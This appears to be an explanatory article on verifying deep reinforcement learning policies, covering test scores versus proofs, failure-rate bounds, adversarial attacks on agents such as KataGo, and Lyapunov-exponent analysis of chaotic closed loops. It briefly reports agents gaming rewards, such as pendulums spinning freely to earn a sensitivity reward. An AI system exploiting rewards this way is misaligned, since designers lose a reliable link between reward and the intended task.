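# Verifying deep reinforcement learning agents: from test performance to proof by way of dynamical systems

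## What a test score shows and what a proof requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. Over many attempts, a training algorithm changes the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a deep neural network to turn states into actions. The network is a function with several layers of simple arithmetic units, and the training algorithm adjusts its numerical weights.

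Formal verification is an older field, developed for software and hardware that people had to be able to trust. Its practitioners write down exactly what a system must do, then try to prove that it always does so. This is relevant to deep reinforcement learning because engineers would like to use learned agents where one failure can injure someone. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to such use.

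### What training maximises

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The trained rule that picks the action is the policy. Running it from a starting state s(0) produces a trajectory s(0), a(0), s(1), a(1) and so on, and each trajectory has a return:

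G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The return G varies from run to run because the starting state varies and the environment may be partly random. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average of G over starting states and chance events. A test score is normally an estimate of this average, which the tester gets by running the policy from a sample of starting states and taking the mean return.

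A policy can have a higher average score than another and still crash more often. Suppose one policy collects 100 points from 999 of every 1,000 starts and crashes, for 0 points, from the remaining one. Its expected return is 99.9. A slower policy that never crashes and collects 98 points from every start has a lower expected return, so an algorithm that correctly maximizes expected return will select the policy that crashes. Designers usually subtract points for a crash, but the algorithm can still accept some crashes in exchange for more points elsewhere. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two more problems with using reward to state requirements. Agents sometimes collect reward in ways the designer didn't intend, and reward functions are awkward for specifying tasks with several parts or a required order.

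### Two machines that beat champions

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. The course was two laps through 11 square gates in an indoor hall, and the drone had one camera, an inertial sensor and no outside positioning system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a fastest time of 16.56 seconds and a top speed of 28.23 metres per second, about 100 km/h. The drone's policy is a tiny network with three layers of 64 units that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It learned in a simulator, where the team randomly varied most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or more so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulated drone and the real one. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, describes the training as "like millions of tries" in Live Science's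 *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

The paper's reliability results are weaker. The team trained six networks, some faster and some more careful, all with the same penalty weight for a crash. The most reliable network completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), though Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware. The network that won the main time trial finished 5 of its 7 flights. With so few flights, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 29% to 96%. The published results give no finishing time for either the drone or its human opponent in the final heat.

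The team ran each network 100 times in the simulator, and about 90% of the runs succeeded. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately model errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. Those errors caused some of the real crashes.

Sony AI's table-tennis robot, Ace, is the other recent case. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists eight professionals it played between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world. A deep reinforcement learning policy with about 4.5 million weights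 plays the rallies, while a separate search procedure finds the serves.

Ace's detailed results, all reported by the company itself, are also more mixed than the headline result. Ace lost every match to one opponent. The matches up to 18 March were internal assessments without external umpires. In the later, umpired matches against four players, Ace won all its matches against two of them, half against another and one-third against the last.

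Both results are achievements in the physical world against strong opponents, and a sample of attempts is the right way to measure a racer or a table-tennis player. But while a racing pilot who crashes in one flight out of nine can still be a champion, an airliner with that record would never carry passengers.

### What a specification demands

A specification states precisely what the agent must always or never do, and the system either satisfies it or does not. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes safety properties ("bad things never happen") from liveness properties ("good things will eventually happen"). A successful verification either shows that all possible executions of the system comply with the specification or produces a counterexample, an execution that violates it.

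Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", lets engineers state requirements without ambiguity. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while people occupy it, and visit the break room at least once. One short formula expresses all three requirements. Precisely stated requirements can still conflict. Singapore's driving handbooks advise a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid crossing a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle may have to break one of these rules to pass a badly parked car on a narrow road.

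For an agent that must avoid certain unsafe states, the basic safety specification is short:

for every allowed start s(0), and for every step k ≥ 0, the state s(k) is not unsafe.

The safety statement must hold at every step from every initial state it covers, so a single unsafe step makes it false, however high the mean return. The step number k has no upper limit, so a run that stays safe until the tester stops it does not show that the agent would have remained safe afterwards.

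Much of the available software checks only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle straight ahead. The tool checks that the network never rates "forward" highest for any sensor reading within a stated noise band. This check requires only the network, not a model of the surroundings. A tool can use the same approach to test whether a small disturbance changes the action. Only three methods in the survey's table analyze several steps.

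A sequence of acceptable decisions can still end badly, because small errors compound and the agent's actions determine which states it meets next. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a case from an autonomous vehicle with conventional, hand-written software. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited the turning rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each component was reasonable on its own, but in a tight turn beside a concrete barrier the vehicle could not steer sharply enough, so it strayed from the path and braked. The lower speed then limited the steering further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. To catch this kind of failure, an engineer has to examine whole trajectories of the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together.

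A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound. Falsification is the deliberate search for a counterexample. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the model, but finding none does not prove the property. Even a sound and complete method analyzes a mathematical model of the system, so its guarantee covers the physical machine only as far as the model is accurate.

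### A closed loop small enough for hand calculation

One number is enough to show the difference between a score and a proof. Let the state s be a position on a line from −4 to 4, with the goal at 0 and a crash at either end. Without control the position moves 20% further from 0 at each step, a little like a pole that tips faster the more it leans. The policy pushes back with an action u, and s′ is the next state:

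u = −clip(0.8s, −0.5, 0.5)

s′ = clip(1.2s + u, −4, 4)

The function clip(x, a, b) returns x when x lies between a and b, and the nearer limit otherwise. So the push grows with the distance from the goal but never exceeds 0.5. This policy can be written exactly as a very small neural network with two rectified linear units: u = 0.5 − relu(0.8s + 0.5) + relu(0.8s − 0.5), where relu returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

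Near the goal, where s lies between −0.625 and 0.625, the push stays within its limit and the rule becomes s′ = 1.2s − 0.8s = 0.4s. Every step removes 60% of the remaining distance. Further out on the positive side the push stays at 0.5, so that s′ = 1.2s − 0.5. Subtracting 2.5 from both sides gives

s′ − 2.5 = 1.2 (s − 2.5).

The gap between the state and 2.5 therefore grows by 20% at each step, on either side of 2.5. A positive state that starts below 2.5 falls until it is under 0.625, then shrinks towards 0. It cannot overshoot 0, because the lowest value the outer rule can produce is 0.25. A state that starts above 2.5 rises to 4 and stays there. Negative states behave the same way with the signs reversed.

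| Start | Next four states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90, 1.78, 1.64, 1.46 | within 0.01 of the goal after 12 steps |
| 2.4 | 2.38, 2.36, 2.33, 2.29 | within 0.01 of the goal after 21 steps |
| 2.5 | 2.50, 2.50, 2.50, 2.50 | stays at 2.5 for ever |
| 2.6 | 2.62, 2.64, 2.67, 2.71 | crashes at step 15 |
| 3.0 | 3.10, 3.22, 3.36, 3.54 | crashes at step 7 |

The starts strictly between −2.5 and 2.5 form the basin of attraction of the goal: all the states whose trajectories settle there. (Strictly speaking the state only gets closer and closer to 0, so "reaching the goal" means coming within some small tolerance such as 0.01.)

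A tester who draws starts only from the interval [−2, 2] will see every run end at the goal, a 100% success rate however many runs there are. If the specification also allows only starts in [−2, 2], it is true, and the algebra above proves it for all of the infinitely many starts in that interval and for unlimited time. If the specification allows starts in [−3, 3], it is false, and s(0) = 3 is a counterexample. With starts spread evenly over this wider interval, one run in six would crash, but the tester would see none of these crashes because they all start outside [−2, 2].

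Checking single decisions would not expose the fault either. At every state other than 0 the policy pushes towards the goal, and at s = 3 it pushes as hard as it can. The crash comes from the closed loop, where the drift of 0.2s away from the goal exceeds the push of 0.5 once s passes 2.5. If the motor can deliver no more than 0.5, further training will not help.

Testing over the right range is better, but the boundary is still easy to miss. If the allowed starts are in [−2.51, 2.51], about 0.4% of them crash, and a tester who samples 100 starts uniformly at random has a 67% chance of seeing no crash. Short tests can also miss crashes. A run that starts at 2.501 crashes only at step 41, so a 40-step test records it as safe.

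The same example shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. Consider a crude method that labels a start safe if it lies within 0.625 of the goal, where the distance to the goal always shrinks, and otherwise gives no result. This method is sound because it never labels a start safe if it leads to a crash, but it is incomplete because it can't prove that the start at 2 is safe or that the start at 3 is unsafe. Many practical methods are also sound but incomplete, though they use better rules.

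### How much failure-free testing can establish

Statistics can turn a clean test record into a bound on the failure rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

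The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3%, and a thousand bound it at about 0.3%. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, which need the exact formula. After the Delft team corrected for an overloaded accelerometer, its race-winning network completed three flights out of three, which Bahnam and colleagues report as a success rate of 100%. By the exact formula, three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The team's good physical explanation for the earlier crashes is better evidence than the three flights.

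The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the policy stays the same, and the starting states in the tests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. In the one-dimensional example, three thousand runs without a failure from [−2, 2] bound the failure rate at 0.1%. This is correct for starting states drawn from [−2, 2], where the true rate is zero, but the true rate for starting states drawn from [−3, 3] is one in six.

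For demanding targets, the rule requires impractically long tests. Suppose the policy may fail at most once in a billion hours, a figure like those used in civil aviation for catastrophic failures. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 × 10⁹, or three billion hours without failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand machines running continuously. If one failure occurs during testing, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining produces a new policy, which must be tested from zero hours again.

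Simulators run faster than real time and can supply many of the test hours, but the resulting bound then applies only to failures in the simulator. The Delft drone's crash rates were the simulated figures that carried over badly to real flight. Showing that a failure rate is extremely low therefore requires some argument about how the system works, as well as a count of its successes.

### The closed loop as a dynamical system

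The algebra that settled the one-dimensional example never mentioned reward. It worked because the policy was fixed. Once training stops, the action is no longer a free choice: the state determines the action, and the state and action together determine the next state. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, make this the foundation of their method. They write π for the policy and T for the environment's transition function, and combine them into a single function f:

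s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k))) = f(s(k))

Mathematicians call this a discrete-time autonomous dynamical system. "Autonomous" here means that f stays the same from step to step. The theory of such systems is much older than reinforcement learning and addresses questions that a test score doesn't answer: where trajectories settle, which starts lead to which end, and how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. In the one-dimensional example, trajectories settle at 0, −4 or 4, and the points 2.5 and −2.5 divide the starts that reach the goal from those that crash. Nasir and Zenati report that this kind of analysis exposed critical flaws in policies that looked successful on reward alone.

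The reduction to a single f requires that the policy always choose the same action in the same state, and that the state contain everything that affects what happens next. If the network has a memory, the state must include it. If the environment involves chance, f gives a range or a distribution of next states instead of one. For a robot like Ace, T would have to include the opponent, and nobody has a transition function for a human player such as Miu Hirano.

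When f is available, we can study its trajectories to determine whether the agent is safe. If the state moves on a line and the network has only two rectified linear units, we can do this by hand. With many state dimensions and thousands or millions of weights, we must instead either compute many trajectories to map the flow approximately or derive bounds that hold for all trajectories at once.

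## How sensitive trained agents are to small disturbances

A robot's sensors always measure its position with a small error. In some closed loops an error like this dies away within a few steps, while in others it grows until the robot does something quite different from what it did in testing. An agent can have a high average score in either case.

### Adversarial noise and adversarial opponents

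In 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues took an attack that researchers had developed against image classifiers and used it on reinforcement learning agents. For each number that the network receives, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would do more harm to the decision. The attacker then shifts every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

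Here x is the observation, L is a loss that grows as the network's decision gets worse, and ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest. An image contains thousands of numbers, so thousands of tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the output, while random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Huang's team with showing that adding these gradient-based shifts to every observation degrades trained agents. Later attacks needed to disturb fewer observations. Kos and Song disturbed only some steps, and Lin and colleagues disturbed the observation only when the gap between the best and the worst action was large.

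These attackers must be able to tamper with the agent's sensor readings. An adversarial policy doesn't need that access, because it is an opponent that makes only legal moves but steers the game towards positions that its victim handles badly.

The best-known example is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go and far stronger than the average human player. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and reports that it won 973 of 1,000 games with KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges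 whether the ring is in danger, and the adversary captures it.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions typical of this attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and two further defences. In one, they alternately trained a victim and an adversary for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines their results with those from the original paper and the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

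| Go program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | original ring attack | 600 | 0% |
| KataGo May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
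| KataGo December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a board position. Each defence worked against the attack it was built for but failed against a newly trained one. The attacks also took fairly little computation, with the gift adversary needing about 6% of the amount used to train its victim. More search helps and almost eliminates one of the new ring attacks, but the final-round adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

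KataGo's May 2023 network lost none of its 400 games against the original adversary at 600 visits. By the rule of three, its failure rate against that adversary is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but this bound doesn't extend to other adversaries. The same generation of KataGo lost 47% of its games against a retrained adversary, even with more search.

Since the transformer fails too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions it misjudges. Their May 2024 network is the most recent with published results against these attacks, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists vulnerability to them among the known imperfections of such agents. Related faults appear in smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026)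 reports that self-play agents in seven environments, including several forms of poker, do badly when an adversary removes selected actions, and that further training doesn't help them recover. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares strong self-play agents in Connect Four and Chomp with a solver that can work out the true winner of each position, and finds that the agents still make decisive errors.

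An adversary's win rate against KataGo doesn't estimate how often KataGo would fail in ordinary play, because ordinary opponents aren't looking for its faults. But if a specification requires KataGo to beat every legal opponent, a single loss shows that KataGo doesn't meet it. KataGo is given the exact board position and rules, so neither a bad sensor nor a bad model of the environment can explain its losses.

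### Measuring how fast small differences grow

Go positions differ by whole stones. A robot's state varies continuously, so it makes sense to ask what happens to a disturbance as its size approaches zero. Start two copies of the closed loop a tiny distance d(0) apart and call their distance after k steps d(k). If d(k) grows roughly like d(0)·e^(λk), then λ is the exponential rate of separation. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is this rate in the long run, for the direction in which the gap grows fastest:

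λ₁ = lim(k→∞) lim(d(0)→0) (1/k) · ln(d(k)/d(0))

In the one-dimensional example, every step near the goal multiplies a gap by 0.4, so λ₁ = ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92. At exactly 2.5, every step multiplies the gap by 1.2, so λ₁ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18.

A state made of n numbers has n exponents. The closed loop stretches and squeezes a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of its volume. Young and Pugeault call a closed loop stable if λ₁ is negative, chaotic if λ₁ is positive and the sum is negative, and unstable if both are positive. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region called a chaotic attractor.

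The signs of the Lyapunov exponents alone don't prove that the region is bounded. Suppose a system multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and another by 0.4 at each step. Its exponents, 0.18 and −0.92, have a negative sum, but almost all its trajectories grow without bound. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) also note in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without chaos.

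Nobody can run a simulation for infinitely many steps, so Young and Pugeault estimate the exponents with a procedure that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980:

1. Take a starting state and make one copy for each dimension of the state, shifted by 0.0001 along that dimension. A robot with 18 state variables needs 18 copies.
2. Run the original and the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
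3. Find each copy's difference from the original. Keep the direction of the first difference, subtract from the second any part that lies along the first, subtract from the third any part that lies along the first two, and so on. This is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation.
4. Record the logarithm of the factor by which each remaining difference has grown, then rescale it to 0.0001.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times. For each direction, add up the logarithms and divide by the 1,000 steps.

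Without the subtraction, all the differences would turn towards the fastest-growing direction and the procedure would measure only λ₁. Without the rescaling, the differences would soon grow as large as the attractor and then stop growing, making the estimate of λ₁ too low.

### Trained walkers that amplify tiny errors

Young and Pugeault applied this procedure to seven simulated tasks: steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run. On each task, they ran three algorithms with three random seeds each, producing 63 policies in total. Two of the algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, learn from stored experience, while the third, Dreamer V3, learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. For each policy, they averaged the exponents over 20 starting states.

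On the point mass and the two pole tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative Lyapunov exponents, so small errors died away. Dreamer's exponents on these tasks were slightly positive. On every walker and cheetah task, all three algorithms produced chaotic closed loops, with a positive λ₁ and a negative sum of exponents. When the robots took no actions, λ₁ was zero, so the chaos came from the policies' control of the robots.

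Dreamer's walking policy scored 949 out of a possible 1,000 and had an exponent of 0.161 per step. To find how quickly an error doubles, set e^(0.161k) = 2, which gives

k = ln 2 / 0.161 ≈ 4.3 steps.

At this rate, an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Better sensors help little, since measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the period of useful prediction by only ln 1000 / 0.161 ≈ 43 steps.

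In one experiment, Young and Pugeault started a walker trained with SAC from the same pose several times, changing only the angle of its torso by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged visibly after about 50 steps and ended with substantially different total rewards. Both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so the change in angle was the only cause.

The state can be chaotic even when the reward is not. Young and Pugeault computed a separate exponent for the sequence of rewards, and on the three simple tasks it was negative even for Dreamer. Dreamer's cart and pole kept moving unpredictably within a small region where every state earned a high reward. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponents were positive too.

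On a flat floor, the walker's λ₁ cannot fall below zero if the state includes its position along the floor and the policy doesn't react to that position. A walker that starts a centimetre further along will stay a centimetre ahead, so the gap never shrinks. Its exponent is therefore better compared with zero than with the clearly negative values of a cart that returns to a fixed point.

### A return that changes abruptly with the policy

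The same amplification affects training. Change one of the policy's weights by a tiny amount δ, and the new trajectory gradually separates from the old one. The gap at step k is about δ·e^(λk), while the discount factor reduces the weight of that step's reward to γᵏ. If λ is smaller than −ln γ, the discount shrinks faster than the gap grows, and a small change in the weights produces a proportionally small change in return. If λ is larger than −ln γ, the amplification wins. For the common choice γ = 0.99, the threshold is

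−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005 per step.

All seven of Dreamer's exponents exceed it, and the exponent for walking is 16 times as large.

The return can't change without limit, because the states are bounded. The gap needs about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps to reach full size. From then on the two policies may collect quite different rewards, but the discount has already cut those rewards to γᵀ of their face value. Substituting T gives the result of Wang and colleagues: the change in return is at most a constant times

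δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ.

α is called the Hölder exponent. When it is below 1, the return can be fractal, meaning that its graph stays jagged however far one zooms in, and there may be no gradient for a training algorithm to follow. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.161, α is about 0.06. Halving the bound on the change in return then requires a change in the weights about 68,000 times smaller, whereas for a smooth function, halving the change in the weights would be enough.

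The theorem sets an upper limit on how rough the return can be, but the return can be smoother than that. A constant reward, for instance, gives a flat return however chaotic the states are. Young and Pugeault (2024) therefore go beyond what Wang and colleagues prove when they summarize the result as showing that the objective "is a fractal" above the threshold. The theorem also concerns an infinite sequence of rewards. Over a finite number of steps, smooth dynamics and a smooth policy give a smooth return, although its slopes can be enormous.

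The return can change abruptly even without chaos. In the one-dimensional example, a state that starts at exactly 2.5 reaches the goal if the maximum push is 0.501 instead of 0.5, and crashes if it is 0.499. The return there changes sharply around one value of one parameter, whereas in a chaotic system it can change sharply almost everywhere.

To test for roughness, Wang and colleagues sampled policies around a randomly chosen one and measured how the variance of the return grew with the spread of the samples. On a log-log plot, a smooth return gives a slope of about 2. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the estimated α was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. These policies were untrained, so the experiment shows that the return can be rough where training starts but is weaker evidence about the region around a good policy.

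Training often succeeds anyway. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites later work by Wang's group in which random variation in a policy's actions during training averages out the finest jaggedness in the objective, though in some environments this smoothing distorts the objective so much that training fails. Engineers usually switch off the randomness at deployment, and they may also round the weights to fit a smaller chip. In a chaotic closed loop, either change can alter individual trajectories, so test results for the original policy may not hold for the deployed one.

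### Training policies to be less sensitive

To reduce this sensitivity, Young and Pugeault (2024) added a penalty to Dreamer's training. Dreamer's learned model is partly random, so it can generate several futures from the same state. The penalty is the variance among three such futures, which serves as an estimate of how fast nearby trajectories separate. It reduced the exponent for Walker Stand from 0.169 to 0.065, which lengthens the time an error takes to double from about 4 steps to about 11, while the score fell from 973 to 962. The exponent for Walker Walk fell only from 0.161 to 0.141, and the exponent for Cartpole Swingup rose from 0.015 to 0.024. Only the point mass task reached a negative exponent.

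They also added random noise to every observation and compared scores on six tasks. The penalized policies scored significantly higher on four and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The task whose exponent fell most gained little under noise, while scores on Cartpole Swingup improved even though its exponent had risen. The exponent measures how quickly one vanishingly small disturbance grows or shrinks, and these results suggest that it poorly predicts how well a policy performs under larger, continual noise.

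In April 2026 the same two researchers published a method that works on finished policies from any algorithm. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that much of the chaos comes from rewards that leave part of the state free. The reward for the walking humanoid robot depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy has no incentive to correct small differences in the limbs. GIFT, short for Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning, fills this gap in three stages. It trains a policy normally, runs it from 128 starts for 1,000 steps each, and keeps the run with the highest total reward as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward that replaces the original one:

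r = 1 / ((κd)² + 1)

At each step, GIFT finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation and takes the next point on that run as the target. Here d is the distance from the new observation to this target, and κ is about 2.4. The reward is 1 when the new observation matches the target and 0.15 at a distance of 1. Because d covers every observed dimension, the policy has to control all of them.

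| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The table gives the maximal exponents for SAC and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). For SAC, the exponent falls by factors of 8 to 56, and on five of the six tasks it drops below the 0.01005 threshold. SAC's scores on the three humanoid tasks also rose by 9% on average, because some of the original policies let the robot fall. The paper claims roughly a tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but in its own figures the largest reduction for PPO is about threefold, and the exponent for Walker Walk rises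 slightly, within the margin of error.

All the exponents remain positive, but the smallest may not indicate chaos. A gap that grows only in proportion to time, a thousandfold over 1,000 steps, gives an estimate of ln 1000 / 1000 ≈ 0.007, which is higher than most of the values after GIFT. Young and Pugeault note that GIFT may fail from starts far from those used to choose the reference run, that the reference run may pass through states that are hard to control, and that the observations may leave out part of the state. A low average over 100 tested starts doesn't prove stability, which requires a Lyapunov function or a similar argument covering every start.

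A low exponent is not worth pursuing for its own sake, because a policy that has barely learned its task can have one. Before GIFT, PPO's exponent for Humanoid Walk was 0.012 and SAC's was 0.192, which made PPO look far more stable. But PPO scored 28 points, while SAC learned to walk and scored 920.

### Why a chaotic agent can still be safe

Young and Pugeault go too far when they conclude in the 2024 paper that "it is impossible to guarantee worst-case performance in a chaotic control system". Chaos makes it impractical to predict exactly where one trajectory will be in the distant future, but a safety specification requires only that no trajectory enter an unsafe state. If every trajectory stays inside a bounded region that contains no unsafe state, the specification holds.

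A small change to the one-dimensional example shows this. Let the policy push with 5 times the distance from the goal instead of 0.8 times, with the same limit of 0.5:

u = −clip(5s, −0.5, 0.5)

Within 0.1 of the goal the rule is now s′ = −3.8s, so the state overshoots the goal. Further out it is still s′ = 1.2s − 0.5 on the positive side, and the mirror image on the negative side. Near the goal, each step therefore multiplies a tiny gap between two runs by either 3.8 or 1.2, and the exponent is at least ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 are at 0.215 and 0.062 after 28 steps.

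Yet no run that starts within 0.38 of the goal leaves that range. If the state is within 0.1 of the goal, the next state is at most 3.8 × 0.1 = 0.38 away. If the state is between 0.1 and 0.38, the rule 1.2s − 0.5 puts the next state between −0.38 and −0.044, and the negative side mirrors this. Every run that starts strictly between −2.5 and 2.5 also ends up in this range. This proves that the closed loop, although chaotic, never crashes from any of these starts. But it fails a stricter specification that requires the state to settle within 0.01 of the goal.

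A chaotic gait could be safe in the same way if the robot's torso always stayed above a certain height, even if nobody could predict where its left foot would be in a minute. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add that the long-run statistics of a chaotic attractor, such as how often the system visits each region, can be stable while single trajectories diverge. Chaos becomes dangerous when the attractor comes close to unsafe states, or when the specification depends on exact timing, as it would when one robot hands a tool to another.

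Some researchers reward agents for seeking out sensitive states. Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, observe that standing upright is a humanoid's most precarious posture but also the one from which it can walk, run or hop. Their reward is based on open-loop exponents, which measure how fast errors would grow if the agent's actions did not respond to them. With this reward alone, four simulated systems, from a pole on a cart to a gibbon-like swinging body, learned to swing upright and balance. With an added reward for forward speed, a two-legged walker ran upright and scored 0.60 on the task's standard measure, compared with 0.10 for the speed reward alone and 0.78 for a hand-designed reward.

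This isn't evidence that a chaotic closed loop is desirable. In the one-dimensional example, the open-loop exponent is ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 at every point short of the ends, while the original policy gives a closed-loop exponent of −0.92 at the goal, so the policy stabilizes an unstable body. The sensitivity reward can also encourage unwanted behavior. Shah and colleagues found that pendulums could earn it by spinning freely and a hopping robot by thrashing about, until the team added damping to the joints.

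A low exponent does not prove safety either. Under the original policy of the one-dimensional example, two runs that start at 3 and 3.0001 both crash into the end at 4 and stay there. Their gap becomes exactly zero, so their long-run exponent is minus infinity, the most stable value possible. The long-run average also does not show temporary growth. A small disturbance to a start at 2.4 grows 22-fold over the first 17 steps, because 2.4 is close to the boundary at 2.5, and then shrinks forever. The long-run exponent for this start is −0.92, the same as for a start right beside the goal. To find the boundary, one has to measure the growth from each start over a limited number of steps, as a finite-time Lyapunov exponent does.

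## Finding barriers by measuring how trajectories separate

Two runs that start on opposite sides of the edge of a basin of attraction end up in different places, even if they start close together. A map of how far each starting state's neighbours move away from it in a fixed number of steps should therefore have a bright line along that edge. Fluid dynamics researchers began drawing such maps in the 1990s, and some engineers now draw them for trained agents.

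### From ocean currents to steered vehicles

Nobody can predict where one drop of oil in the Gulf of Mexico will be next month, because a tiny change in its starting point changes its whole path. The shape of the slick is easier to predict. *Lagrangian Coherent Structures* (Haller, 2015) explains that certain curves in the water (surfaces, in three dimensions) organize the motion around them. Neighbouring water moves away from a repelling curve and gathers along an attracting one, and the curves drift with the flow. Haller and Yuan named them Lagrangian coherent structures (LCSs) in 2000, using "Lagrangian" because the analysis follows individual particles. WhyDoMath's *A Moveable Feast* describes an LCS as "a mobile separatrix with, at worst, a slow leak". A separatrix is a line between regions whose particles behave differently in the long run.

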